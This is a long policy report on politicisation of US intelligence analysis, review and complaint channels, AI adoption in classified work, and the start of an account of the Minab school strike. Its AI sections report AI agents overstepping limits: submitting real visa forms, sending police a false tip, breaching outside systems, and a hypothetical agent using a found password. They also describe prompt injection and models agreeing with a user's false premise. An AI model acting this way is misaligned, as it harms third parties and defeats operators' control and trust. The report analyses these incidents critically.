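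The CIA's Red Cell, which director George Tenet set up just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, has a more modest purpose. It writes short, speculative papers to make officials consider unfamiliar possibilities. One from 2010, which WikiLeaks published, was about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The papers are not meant to give the most likely reading of the evidence, so counting their correct predictions would be the wrong test. But nobody has published a better test, such as whether the papers' readers later noticed things that other officials missed.

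### Assigned and sincere dissent

*Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, a 2001 paper by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, tested whether an assigned devil's advocate helps a group think as well as a sincere dissenter does. Some groups faced a person who really disagreed with them. Others faced a devil's advocate whose real opinion they either did not know, knew to match the role or knew to contradict it. The sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than all three kinds of devil's advocate. Related work by Nemeth and colleagues suggests this is because people who hear a devil's advocate tend to think up more arguments for what they already believe.

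The role did harm even when people knew the advocate agreed with the assigned position, perhaps because people feel less need to answer an objection that someone was told to make. Kissinger similarly worried that rival views would become stylized if presidents routinely ordered them.

The experiments used short discussions among people with no responsibility for the result, and they measured the quality of thinking rather than the accuracy of forecasts. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate's critique than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. An agency with no sincere dissenters may therefore gain from appointing a devil's advocate. But if it has someone like Siman-Tov, it would probably do better to make sure his papers reach its leaders.

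### When a second team adds information

A second opinion is most valuable when its errors are independent of those in the first. Suppose two teams are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. When they agree, they are right 94 percent of the time if their errors are independent. If the second team instead follows the first in nine cases out of ten, that figure falls to 81 percent.

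Giving a rival team the same evidence limits its independence. The team can find a bad inference, but it will struggle to discover that a source is lying if both teams received the same misleading description of him. The Energy Department's experts were useful dissenters on Iraq's aluminium tubes because they knew things about centrifuges that most other analysts did not. An agency that wants a second team to add information should look for different expertise and let the team ask for new evidence, such as an interview with the source or a physical test. Separate offices or famous names do not guarantee independence, nor does a second AI model trained much like the first.

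The organisers must also be prepared for the team to agree with the original judgment. They can choose members with different views, or not tell them which answer the sponsor wants, as in a blind audit of an AI model. If only committed advocates have the necessary knowledge, the organisers can appoint some from each side and have someone with no stake in the result weigh their arguments.

Both teams should write down their probabilities before they meet and again afterwards. The first set shows how independent the teams were, and comparing it with the second shows whether the argument changed anyone's mind. Scoring both sets once the outcomes are known would show whether the debate made the forecasts more accurate or only more alike. The agencies could have done this in 1976 with very little effort compared with assembling the teams.

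## Do the correctives hold when leaders dislike the finding?

Standards and rival teams help only if an agency's leaders are willing to hear the result. When they are not, US agencies have channels for analysts to complain, dissent or go to Congress. Nearly all of these channels end in a report or a recommendation, and the people who can act on it are often the ones the analysts complained about.

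### Who can order a correction

The 2004 Act requires the Director of National Intelligence to name an official in ODNI to whom analysts can take complaints of bias, political pressure or poor tradecraft. This official, the analytic ombuds, may counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries, according to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of Responsibilities Relating to Analytic Integrity*. Congress did not give the ombuds power to make anyone testify or to change or withdraw a paper.

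Under ICD 203, analysts outside ODNI must first take a complaint through their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those procedures would not keep it confidential. Since the 2022 amendment, the ombuds has reported to the Deputy Director for Mission Integration, who also runs the grading of products across all the agencies. In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, a fierce critique of ODNI's recent leaders, Curlee and Feinberg (2026) note that the same deputy's office oversees the president's daily briefing and the National Intelligence Council. An analyst who thinks the Council distorted a paper therefore complains to an ombuds whose boss oversees the Council.

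Since December 2020, the law has required the CIA to have its own ombudsman. The U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity* requires this official to investigate complaints, decide whether bias or politicization occurred and recommend a remedy. The CIA's director appoints the ombudsman, but the ombudsman also reports to the congressional intelligence committees, which makes complaints harder to suppress.

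| Channel | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI analytic ombuds | Inquire, arbitrate, recommend | Cannot compel testimony or a correction |
| CIA ombudsman | Investigate, rule on bias, report to Congress | Cannot impose a remedy |
| Inspectors general | Investigate, demand documents, report to Congress | Cannot rewrite analysis |
| Written dissent | Show readers the disagreement | Does not change the main judgment |
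| Congressional intelligence committees | Compel testimony, control money, change the law | Cannot rewrite or recall a paper |
| Director of National Intelligence and agency heads | Order a revision, recall a paper, dismiss staff | Cannot make another agency agree |

Only the officials in the last row can correct a paper directly. Even the intelligence community's inspector general, who requires Senate confirmation, works under the director's "general supervision", according to the statute on govinfo.

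Inspectors general have had some effect, usually after the event. The Department of Homeland Security promised new guidance and training after its inspector general criticised interference in one of its intelligence products, ClearanceJobs reported. By then a new administration had taken office, and the department blamed the interference on the previous one, so it had little to lose by accepting the criticism.

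### The 2020 election

Barry Zulauf was the ODNI ombuds in autumn 2020. Ombuds in three agencies had already brought him complaints about intelligence on election threats when the Senate committee asked him, on 29 October, for an independent review. In a report dated 6 January 2021, he concluded that there had been "politicization from above and below" (ODNI, 2021).

Part of the trouble was vocabulary. Specialists on Russia had an official glossary of terms for influence campaigns, though few people outside the election-threat community seemed to know it, and specialists on China had none. Policymakers noticed that the two groups described similar activities differently and with different levels of confidence. Zulauf also found that China analysts were reluctant to see their work brought forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies, which he considered a breach of the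 rule that analysis must be independent of politics. Russia analysts, by contrast, complained that managers held back their work because policymakers did not welcome it.

Pressure from above took several forms. In March 2020 a senior counterintelligence official, William Evanina, delivered talking points that misstated the agencies' agreed view. He had assumed they were accurate, and Zulauf found no one who admitted writing them. The National Intelligence Council's chair rewrote a draft paper so that it opened with what the agencies did not know, and defended the change as good tradecraft. Richard Grenell, the acting director, then held the paper for weeks before it came out in May, and Zulauf thought some of the editing looked politically motivated. That summer the next director, John Ratcliffe, insisted on adding material about China to another paper, though he knew analysts disagreed.

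The pressure from below targeted dissenters. In October, two of the Council's officers wrote a memo offering an alternative view of China's actions. CIA managers pressed officers, including some on loan from the CIA who would eventually have to return, to withdraw their support. ODNI published the memo anyway.

Ratcliffe told Zulauf that he knew his conclusions were right, "based on the intelligence that I see", and that a senior leader's questions are not politicization. The next day he issued his own three-page statement, which alleged "undue pressure" on analysts who held the alternative view, according to The Washington Times (2021). He also accepted Zulauf's recommendations, including written instead of verbal instructions, exchanges between Russia and China specialists, and a ban on backchannel intimidation. Zulauf did not interview Grenell, who had left ODNI and was no longer under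 the ombuds's jurisdiction.

ODNI's graders had missed all of this. At Zulauf's request, they scored election products from January to October 2020 in the usual way and found no sign of politicization. Zulauf explained that the signs would be in the editing and coordination. A grader who sees only the finished text can't tell that an official delayed it for weeks or removed a warning.

The ombuds did better because he could listen to analysts in confidence and read their emails. But his report came two months after the election, and he judged how people had behaved, not who was right about China. He wrote in an essay after leaving the post that objectivity depends on formal processes and sometimes on personal courage (Zulauf, 2021).

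Both political camps found support in the report. The Washington Examiner's *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies* led with the report's findings on the China analysts, while The National Interest's *Depoliticizing Intelligence* cited the report against Grenell and Ratcliffe. Five years later, AllSides' *US intel hid Chinese 2020 election meddling from Trump* (2026) carried previously unreported remarks from the review, including one that called Trump "that vulgarian in the Oval Office". The remarks strengthen the case that some analysts were biased, but the headline goes further than Zulauf's public report, which described analysts as hesitant to call China's actions interference.

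### The Venezuela memo

In spring 2025 the Trump administration was using a wartime law to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Its legal case depended on the claim that the government of Nicolás Maduro was directing the gang. In a memo dated 7 April, the National Intelligence Council judged that Maduro's government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. FBI analysts mostly agreed, but thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate. The memo included a judgment, a degree of likelihood and a partial dissent, as the standards require.

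According to Curlee and Feinberg, Director Tulsi Gabbard's chief of staff, Joe Kent, pressed the Council's acting chair to "rethink" the assessment. The chair refused, and in May Gabbard removed him and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence. The *New York Times* reported an email in which Kent asked for rewriting so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president.

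That email is stronger evidence of motive than the timing of the dismissals, because the reason it gives for the rewrite has nothing to do with Venezuela. Gabbard may still have believed that the Council was biased. If so, she could have published a competing analysis, asked the ombuds to investigate, or explained which evidence the Council had mishandled. Any of these would have let outsiders judge her claim.

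In August 2025 Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicizing intelligence, mishandling information and violating tradecraft standards. One of them, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years, writes in The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet* of learning this from a friend who had seen Gabbard's post on X, and adds that the post did not specify which standards anyone had violated. Gabbard said that the agencies must uphold the values of the Constitution, according to The Washington Times (2025). Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* (2025) reports the lawyer Mark Zaid's objection that publishing the names may have broken the Privacy Act.

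ICD 203 is meant for assessing papers. Someone who gets a poor grade can reread the paper and argue with the grader, but an official accused of unspecified tradecraft violations has no specific charge to answer.

### The CIA reviews an old assessment

In January 2017 US agencies published their assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election and that Vladimir Putin had aspired to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in the judgment about Putin's aim, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. After becoming CIA director in 2025, Ratcliffe had the agency's analysts review the assessment against ICD 203, and he released their review that July.

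The reviewers found real problems. The drafters had only a few weeks, strict compartmentation limited who could see the evidence, and agency heads were unusually involved. John Brennan, then the CIA's director, had favoured including material from the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump, although senior CIA analysts warned him against it. The reviewers thought the evidence did not justify high confidence in the judgment about Putin's aim. However, they did not dispute the credibility of the main secret report behind that judgment or overturn the finding that Russia had interfered.

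Ratcliffe described the results more harshly, saying that agency heads had "created a politically charged environment that triggered an atypical analytic process" (quoted in Wiggins 2025). The assessment's principal author, now retired, replied that nobody higher up had interfered with the findings on Russia and called the release "100 percent a political move". In 2020 the Senate Intelligence Committee, under a Republican chairman, had also found the assessment sound, and analysts had told it that they were under no political pressure. Interviews are weak evidence about political pressure, as Kerr's remark about the Iraq analysts suggests, but the committee had less reason than Ratcliffe to want a particular answer.

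The review's supporters argued reasonably that it was overdue. Agencies rarely recheck important papers, and this one had faults that a grader should want to know about. The problem is that Ratcliffe chose the paper. He had long criticised the Russia investigations, and the ombuds had documented his own disputed role in election intelligence.

Even honest reviewers can make an agency's work more biased if its leaders choose what gets reviewed. Suppose an agency has published 100 assessments, 50 welcome to its leaders and 50 unwelcome, and one in five of each kind is seriously flawed. The leaders order a careful review of only the unwelcome ones. The reviewers find and correct the ten flawed assessments in that group, and every correction is justified. But the ten flawed assessments that the leaders like go uncorrected, so all the remaining errors favour the leaders. Choosing assessments by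 lottery would avoid this, as would reviewing one welcome assessment for every unwelcome one.

### The damage in Iran

In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump said the attack had "obliterated" them. An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) contradicted him. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that the agency had begun the assessment without a specific request because such reviews were its normal job. After the press reported the results, the White House and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were angry with the agency's leaders.

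Hegseth objected that the assessment was preliminary and that the agency itself had low confidence in it. The CIA said that newer intelligence showed severe damage. These objections were reasonable grounds for continuing the analysis, but not for dismissing anyone over it.

In August Hegseth dismissed the DIA's director, Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence. Two other senior officers lost their posts the same day, which makes it less certain that the Iran assessment was the cause.

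Other people may draw their own conclusions from a dismissal, whatever the real reason for it. In 2026, Pentagon leaders did not order the same kind of review after an American strike hit an Iranian school. One of Cohen's sources says they wanted to avoid a repeat of the earlier Iran episode, but a US official said an independent investigation had replaced the review.

When people stop reporting bad news, leaders also learn less from good news. Suppose there is an even chance that an operation went badly, and that analysts report nine failures in ten. A leader who hears of no problem can then be 91 percent sure that the operation went well. If fear makes analysts report only three failures in ten, that leader can be only 59 percent sure.

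*What They Want to Hear* (Curlee 2026) argues that firings and clearance revocations are teaching analysts to keep quiet. This is plausible but hard to measure, because there is no record of the judgments analysts don't dare to write. *CIA Concerns* (Outside the Beltway 2026) describes a survey in which CIA analysts worried about political influence on their objectivity. Such worry is the sort of early sign that an annual survey can pick up, though it doesn't prove that the analysts changed any judgments.

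### The review offices in late 2026

Gabbard stepped down in June 2026, and Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, acting director. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees warned Pulte against large staff cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers warn acting DNI against workforce shakeup*). Within days he had removed about 50 people (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). Trump defended the cuts by saying ODNI was unnecessary or too big.

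According to Curlee and Feinberg, Pulte also fired at least 21 career staff on the National Intelligence Council and the head of Mission Integration, who supervised the ombuds and ran the grading program. The law still requires ODNI to have an ombuds and to review finished products. It is not publicly clear whether anyone held the ombuds post in late 2026 or how many graders remained. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* had already observed that the administration was tightening ODNI's control over finished intelligence through removals and reorganisation, without changing the law.

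In December 2025, Congress ordered a yearly survey of analytic objectivity across the agencies (Congress 2025). The same law requires ODNI to send the committees an annual list of every product reported to the ombuds, a requirement that expires in December 2027. But it ended the requirement that ODNI brief the committees each year on what its graders found when they reviewed products.

Jay Clayton became director in August 2026. He wants ODNI to return to its "traditional" functions, such as coordinating the agencies, and has closed a team that Gabbard set up to declassify old files (Palmer, 2026, *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, relaying the *New York Times*). He has also asked back some of the staff whom ODNI had returned to their home agencies (Lynch, 2026, *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*, citing NBC News). These are signs of repair,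 but his plans for the ombuds and the graders are not publicly clear. At his confirmation hearing, he declined to say who had won the 2020 election (CBS News, 2026, *Senate committee advances Jay Clayton's nomination for intelligence chief over Democrats' opposition*). That suggests he may not readily defend an unwelcome finding, though nominees often avoid questions that they would answer in office.

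The committees are also receiving less intelligence. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, cite eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter who say that intelligence sharing with Congress and within the government has slowed and sometimes stopped. Committees can summon witnesses, but without this intelligence they may not know there is something to ask about.

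A pending bill would write the analytic standards into law, so that a director could add to them but not weaken them. The agencies would measure their own compliance and use the results to evaluate staff. Most papers, except those for the president's daily briefing, would need a section explaining their tradecraft. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that members rejected additional protections for whistleblowers by nine votes to eight. Senator Ron Wyden, who sponsored those protections, called the bill a "dramatic retreat" from oversight, but he welcomed a provision giving inspectors general seven days to tell whistleblowers how to approach the committees securely.

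### Isn't correcting analysts part of a leader's job?

Voters can remove a president, and the Senate confirms the president's intelligence director, but nobody elects analysts. If analysts shade their work to obstruct a policy they dislike, somebody has to stop them. Zulauf's report is good evidence that this can happen, and a director who had ignored the China analysts' behaviour would have neglected his duty. Leaders can also be right when most of their experts are wrong. A CIA director who had insisted on proof that Curveball was honest would have improved the Iraq estimate.

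This argument justifies asking hard questions, ordering more work and overruling analysts, but not hiding that any of this happened. The dissenting footnotes of Kent's day kept such disagreements visible. Zulauf similarly held in 2021 that a director may have an analytic opinion of his own if the intelligence supports it, but should not present it as the agencies' joint view. Keeping the opinions separate lets policymakers read both and lets later reviewers check which was right.

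Dismissal for bias is sometimes justified too, but the accusation needs a judge other than the official whose policy or reputation the analysis threatened. The internal channels don't fully provide one, since the ombuds and the inspector general both work under the director. The congressional committees are independent of the director but divided by party. They could appoint a small panel of cleared reviewers from both parties and give it the disputed papers mixed with some the director had praised, without saying which were which. If the panel found the same faults in both groups, the director would have a case for better training, but not for firing only the analysts whose findings were unwelcome.

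## How is AI used in classified work, and how can it fail there?

The analysts in the cases so far read the sources and wrote the judgments themselves, sometimes badly. US intelligence agencies are now using AI for parts of both tasks, including large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The public knows about this mainly from speeches and contract announcements, which describe what officials want from the software but contain little about how well it works.

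### What the CIA has announced

In a speech on 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis gave a rare official account of the agency's use of AI. He said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The projects included data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

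Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a CIA report as the work of AI alone. It isn't publicly clear whether this was a raw report or a finished judgment, or whether anyone checked it before it went out. Those details matter because using AI to turn a foreign broadcast into a standard report is much less risky than using it to estimate a government's intentions.

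Ellis also described AI "coworkers" that the CIA plans to build into all its analytic platforms, within two years according to Semafor. They would sort incoming material, flag trends, help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. He said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But an analyst who starts from a finished draft has already accepted its framing of the question, and framing is a large part of the thinking. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

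At the end of June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, promised to take "smart risks" with AI and to "course correct", saying "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech", as quoted by DiMolfetta (2026) in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. He also reorganised the offices that buy and run the agency's technology, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). Waiting is risky too, because a message that nobody has time to read may contain a warning. But the agency can correct course only after somebody notices an error, and secrecy already makes errors difficult to notice.

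### Whose models

The Pentagon's main AI portal, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). As of 31 August, it offered Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal handles sensitive but unclassified material, so we can't infer anything from its popularity about how AI is used on classified documents.

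On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their products on classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns Grok's maker, xAI. OpenAI and SpaceX products were already in military use, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). An agreement permits a company to deploy its products but does not prove that anyone is using them, and some of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had not told Congress or the public how it uses these tools. The CIA has not published a list of the models it uses.

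Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is not on the Pentagon's list. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Several civilian agencies then dropped Claude as well, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). A federal judge ruled the Pentagon's actions illegal in late August, but Claude was still not on GenAI.mil at the end of the month.

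Ellis said that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it, and wants several suppliers. The Pentagon had a related worry, because from the military's point of view a model that refuses lawful work is unreliable. Contract records show that it asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. But a refusal is the easiest kind of failure to notice, because the user doesn't get what they asked for, whereas an answer that cites an invented source looks successful.

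### One message in five steps

Suppose a US agency intercepts a message from an army officer in a Spanish-speaking country. The officer tells a friend that, according to a driver, the general does not rule out moving the missiles to the coast. The message and the errors in the five steps below are invented, but the steps combine tools that different agencies use or plan to use.

**Triage.** The National Security Agency uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages, so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant messages among millions of intercepts, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million messages matter, and the software passes on 10,000, including 950 of those that matter. That is a good result, but the other 50 are among the 990,000 rejected messages. Someone who read 1,000 of the rejects at random would have a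 95 percent chance of finding none of them. If the officer called the missiles "the pipes", his message could easily be among the 50.

**Translation.** The officer wrote that the general *no descarta*, "does not rule out", moving the missiles. If the software drops the *no*, the English will read as though the general has ruled it out. The software might also write that he "plans" to move them. An analyst who knows no Spanish sees fluent English whether the translation is right or wrong. A linguist would catch the mistake, but agencies buy translation software partly so that linguists don't have to read everything.

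The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise public information and answer analysts' questions about it. A similar tool for secret material might find three more messages that repeat the driver's story and report that "multiple sources" expect the missiles to move, without mentioning the driver or the general's indecision. An analyst who read all four intercepts would see the problem, but colleagues at another agency may only have permission to read the summary.

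Suppose an analyst asks an AI coworker to explain why a general is moving his missiles. The request assumes that he is moving them, and the model answers as if that were true. It calls the move "very likely" and cites a satellite report. Anyone who looks up the report's number will find out within a minute if it doesn't exist, but if the report is real and shows a different base, someone has to read it to catch the error.

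**Tradecraft check.** Another AI tool checks the draft against ICD 203. The draft passes because it describes its sources, uses an approved probability term and mentions an alternative. But the tool was not given the Spanish message. ODNI's graders had the same problem with the election papers in 2020. The check would be even weaker if the tool used a model similar to the one that wrote the draft, because both might make the same mistakes.

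If each of the five steps preserves the meaning 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain preserves it only 77 percent of the time. That alone doesn't justify going back to doing everything by hand, because people make errors too. In 2002 they turned one doubtful source into "multiple sensitive sources" without AI, and human translators get tired. A fair assessment would compare the chain's error rate with that of the old process, including everything that nobody had time to read.

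The human checks are also slow. The Cipher Brief piece points out that software may find a connection in seconds, while the analyst waits hours or days for other agencies to coordinate and for someone to validate the sources. Managers will be tempted to shorten that wait, even though people are most likely to spot the errors during it. According to the same piece, some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

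### Errors without an aim

All the mistakes in the example are the kind that an unreliable AI system makes, and each of them calls for a different check.

| Failure | In the example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misread source | The satellite report does not exist or shows another base | Look up the citation and read it |
| Omission | The message about "the pipes" never reaches an analyst | Search the rejected messages |
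| False confidence | "Does not rule out" becomes "very likely" | Compare the draft with the original, and score many such judgments later |
| Agreement with the user | The model accepts that the missiles are moving | Ask again without the assumption |

US agencies do not appear to have published how often any of these failures occur on classified material. Failure rates from public tests would be a poor substitute, because they depend heavily on the documents and on how people phrase their questions. Intelligence reports are fragmentary, and some are deliberately false.

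An agency could measure some of these rates itself with little work. If it checked 300 randomly chosen citations and found no invented ones, it could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 1 percent. Measuring omissions would take far more work, as the triage example shows.

### Actions nobody ordered

An AI agent can also do something its user never asked for. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), voluntary US government guidance for companies that train and test advanced AI, defines this kind of failure. It refers to advanced AI systems by the administration's term, "super intelligence" (SI). An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. Such actions count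 as an incident even if they harm nobody outside the organisation. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

Suppose an agent on a classified network is asked to summarise one file. It finds a password in a shared folder and uses it to open a compartment its user isn't cleared for. That is a control incident, even if the summary is excellent and no secrets leak. If the network had blocked the password, the attempt would probably count as a near miss.

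Under this definition, most invented sources are not control incidents, because the model was doing its assigned task and did it badly. An invented source might count as one if the model made it up to get past a human reviewer. The finished paper would look the same in both cases, so an investigator would need a record of what the model did while producing it to tell them apart.

The guidance also excludes actions that an adversary caused. One example is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. The exclusion is reasonable for sorting incidents by cause, but spy agencies collect documents from people who have strong reasons to deceive them. A foreign service that suspected the Americans of using AI for triage could plant a sentence telling the software to ignore the message. An agency that counted only control incidents would leave such an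 attack out of its figures.

### The visa applications

Anthropic disclosed a case in October 2026 that fits the definition well. During a test, one of its models had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

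The model filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. A State Department official said the department had processed none of them and its systems were never compromised, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The White House called Anthropic's various incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told AI companies that reporting such events was not optional.

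Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of behaviour, including sending sensitive forms to real websites and getting around restrictions on data. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than its earlier security incidents. That seems right about the damage from the visa forms. But Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September, roughly four months after the first application, which is less reassuring. In July, another of its models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, which the company also didn't detect until late September.

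The visa case falls somewhere between unreliability and misalignment. The model looked for another way to finish its assigned task and used means that nobody had approved, which goes beyond the kind of slip a translator might make. But nothing public suggests that the visa served any goal beyond that task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes the earlier, more serious incidents to "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" and motivated reasoning, along with weak operational security.

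Other companies have had such incidents too. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### How often does this happen?

Published counts of uninstructed actions differ greatly. The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

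Anthropic itself searched for a narrower kind of incident, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four such cases. The first search found three, and a later check of transcripts that the search had missed found the fourth. Anthropic then searched much more widely and found nothing else as severe.

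| Setting | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search, of hacking tests that might have reached the internet | 3 in about 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 in about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest, largely because Anthropic and the institute counted different things. The British runs gave the model an opportunity and a reason to attack something. In a vast number of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no internet access and so could not have broken into outside systems. Claude also reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so the count depends on how well Claude recognises misconduct by Claude.

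None of these figures is an estimate for an intelligence agency. Nearly all public evidence about either kind of failure comes from unclassified settings, and these tests ran without the usual safeguards. A useful rate for a classified network would be the number of sessions in which an agent exceeded its permissions divided by the number in which it had a chance to, but outsiders have neither number.

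Classified networks are separate from the internet, so a model on one of them could not have filed a visa application. But they do contain databases, email and compartments, so an agent there could still break many other limits. Officials should also check that a system is as isolated as they believe. In Anthropic's four serious cases, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

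### The argument inside the profession

Intelligence officers disagree about how much of their work to hand over to AI, and some of the debate has appeared in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) are among the enthusiasts. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer who ran the agency's Digital Futures office, and her co-authors work there as strategists. Their paper, *Emergent Intelligence*, proposes replacing the traditional sequence of collection, analysis and delivery with teams of people and AI systems that do all three at once.

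They expect this to happen in three phases, and acknowledge that the plan relies on substantial advances in AI. AI first automates routine tasks, then becomes an active collaborator, and finally acts as a "strategic partner" that can find and exploit opportunities to influence adversaries on its own. The teams would make decisions within their mission without referring them to superiors. People would keep oversight and the final decision.

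Their strongest point is that data now flows faster than the process was designed to handle. But in the second phase, AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps" in the reporting, which should worry anyone who remembers the Iraq estimate. Under ICD 203, a plausible guess that software used to fill a gap would count as an assumption. Unless the system labels it clearly, the next analyst may mistake it for a report.

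Sceptics in the journal worry more about how AI affects analysts. Its answers sound authoritative, so people under time pressure may give them too much weight. It may also steer everyone towards the most common interpretation, which rival teams and devil's advocates are meant to challenge. Junior analysts learn judgment partly by arguing over drafts with senior ones, so they may learn less if AI writes the drafts. The sceptics want agencies to label AI's contributions, use several models and investigate the mistakes that follow from AI-derived judgments.

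Both camps want people to remain in charge, so much of the dispute is about whether people can check AI's work. An analyst with 40 hours to read 200 documents has 12 minutes for each. If AI lets the same analyst cover 2,000, that leaves 72 seconds for each. Grunspan and colleagues assign officers to verify AI's output but offer no evidence of how well officers would do this at that pace. The sceptics' fears about lost skill are plausible but also lack measurements from real intelligence work.

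Refusing to change has risks too. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the agencies could become obsolete before they realize it. If policymakers can get a quick answer from a commercial chatbot, they may stop waiting for a careful one from the CIA.

In *ai and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin defines intelligence as decision-makers delegating the work of seeing the world and making sense of it. By that definition, an analyst who lets AI read the intercepts is delegating the work again. A policymaker who doubts a judgment can still question the analyst, but the analyst needs to have read enough of the evidence to answer.

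## How has the US military investigated the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab. The US military was using AI that day to help process targets. Its inquiry into the strike remains secret, so most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials, who disagree about how much the AI mattered.

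### The strike and the dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, that the school's staff called parents to pick up their children, and that state media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country were closing. The strike came at about 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while many pupils were still waiting. It hit at least five buildings in the compound.

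Iranian state media soon reported 168 deaths, and Iranian officials have said that more than 175 children and teachers died, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Later counts are lower and more detailed. The Minab prosecutor's final figure, reported in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the pupils, 73 were boys, though many reports call it a girls' school. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths. Airwars, an independent group in London, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168.

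The Airwars count is the strongest evidence for a minimum death toll, because others can check its list of names. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet, and the number 168 became a slogan that its football team wore on pins at the World Cup. But even the lowest count makes this one of the deadliest American strikes on civilians in decades.

### How a school stayed on the target list

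The school building had once belonged to the base. A *New York Times* analysis, summarised in Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), found that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the military's target database, still listed the building as part of the base in 2026.

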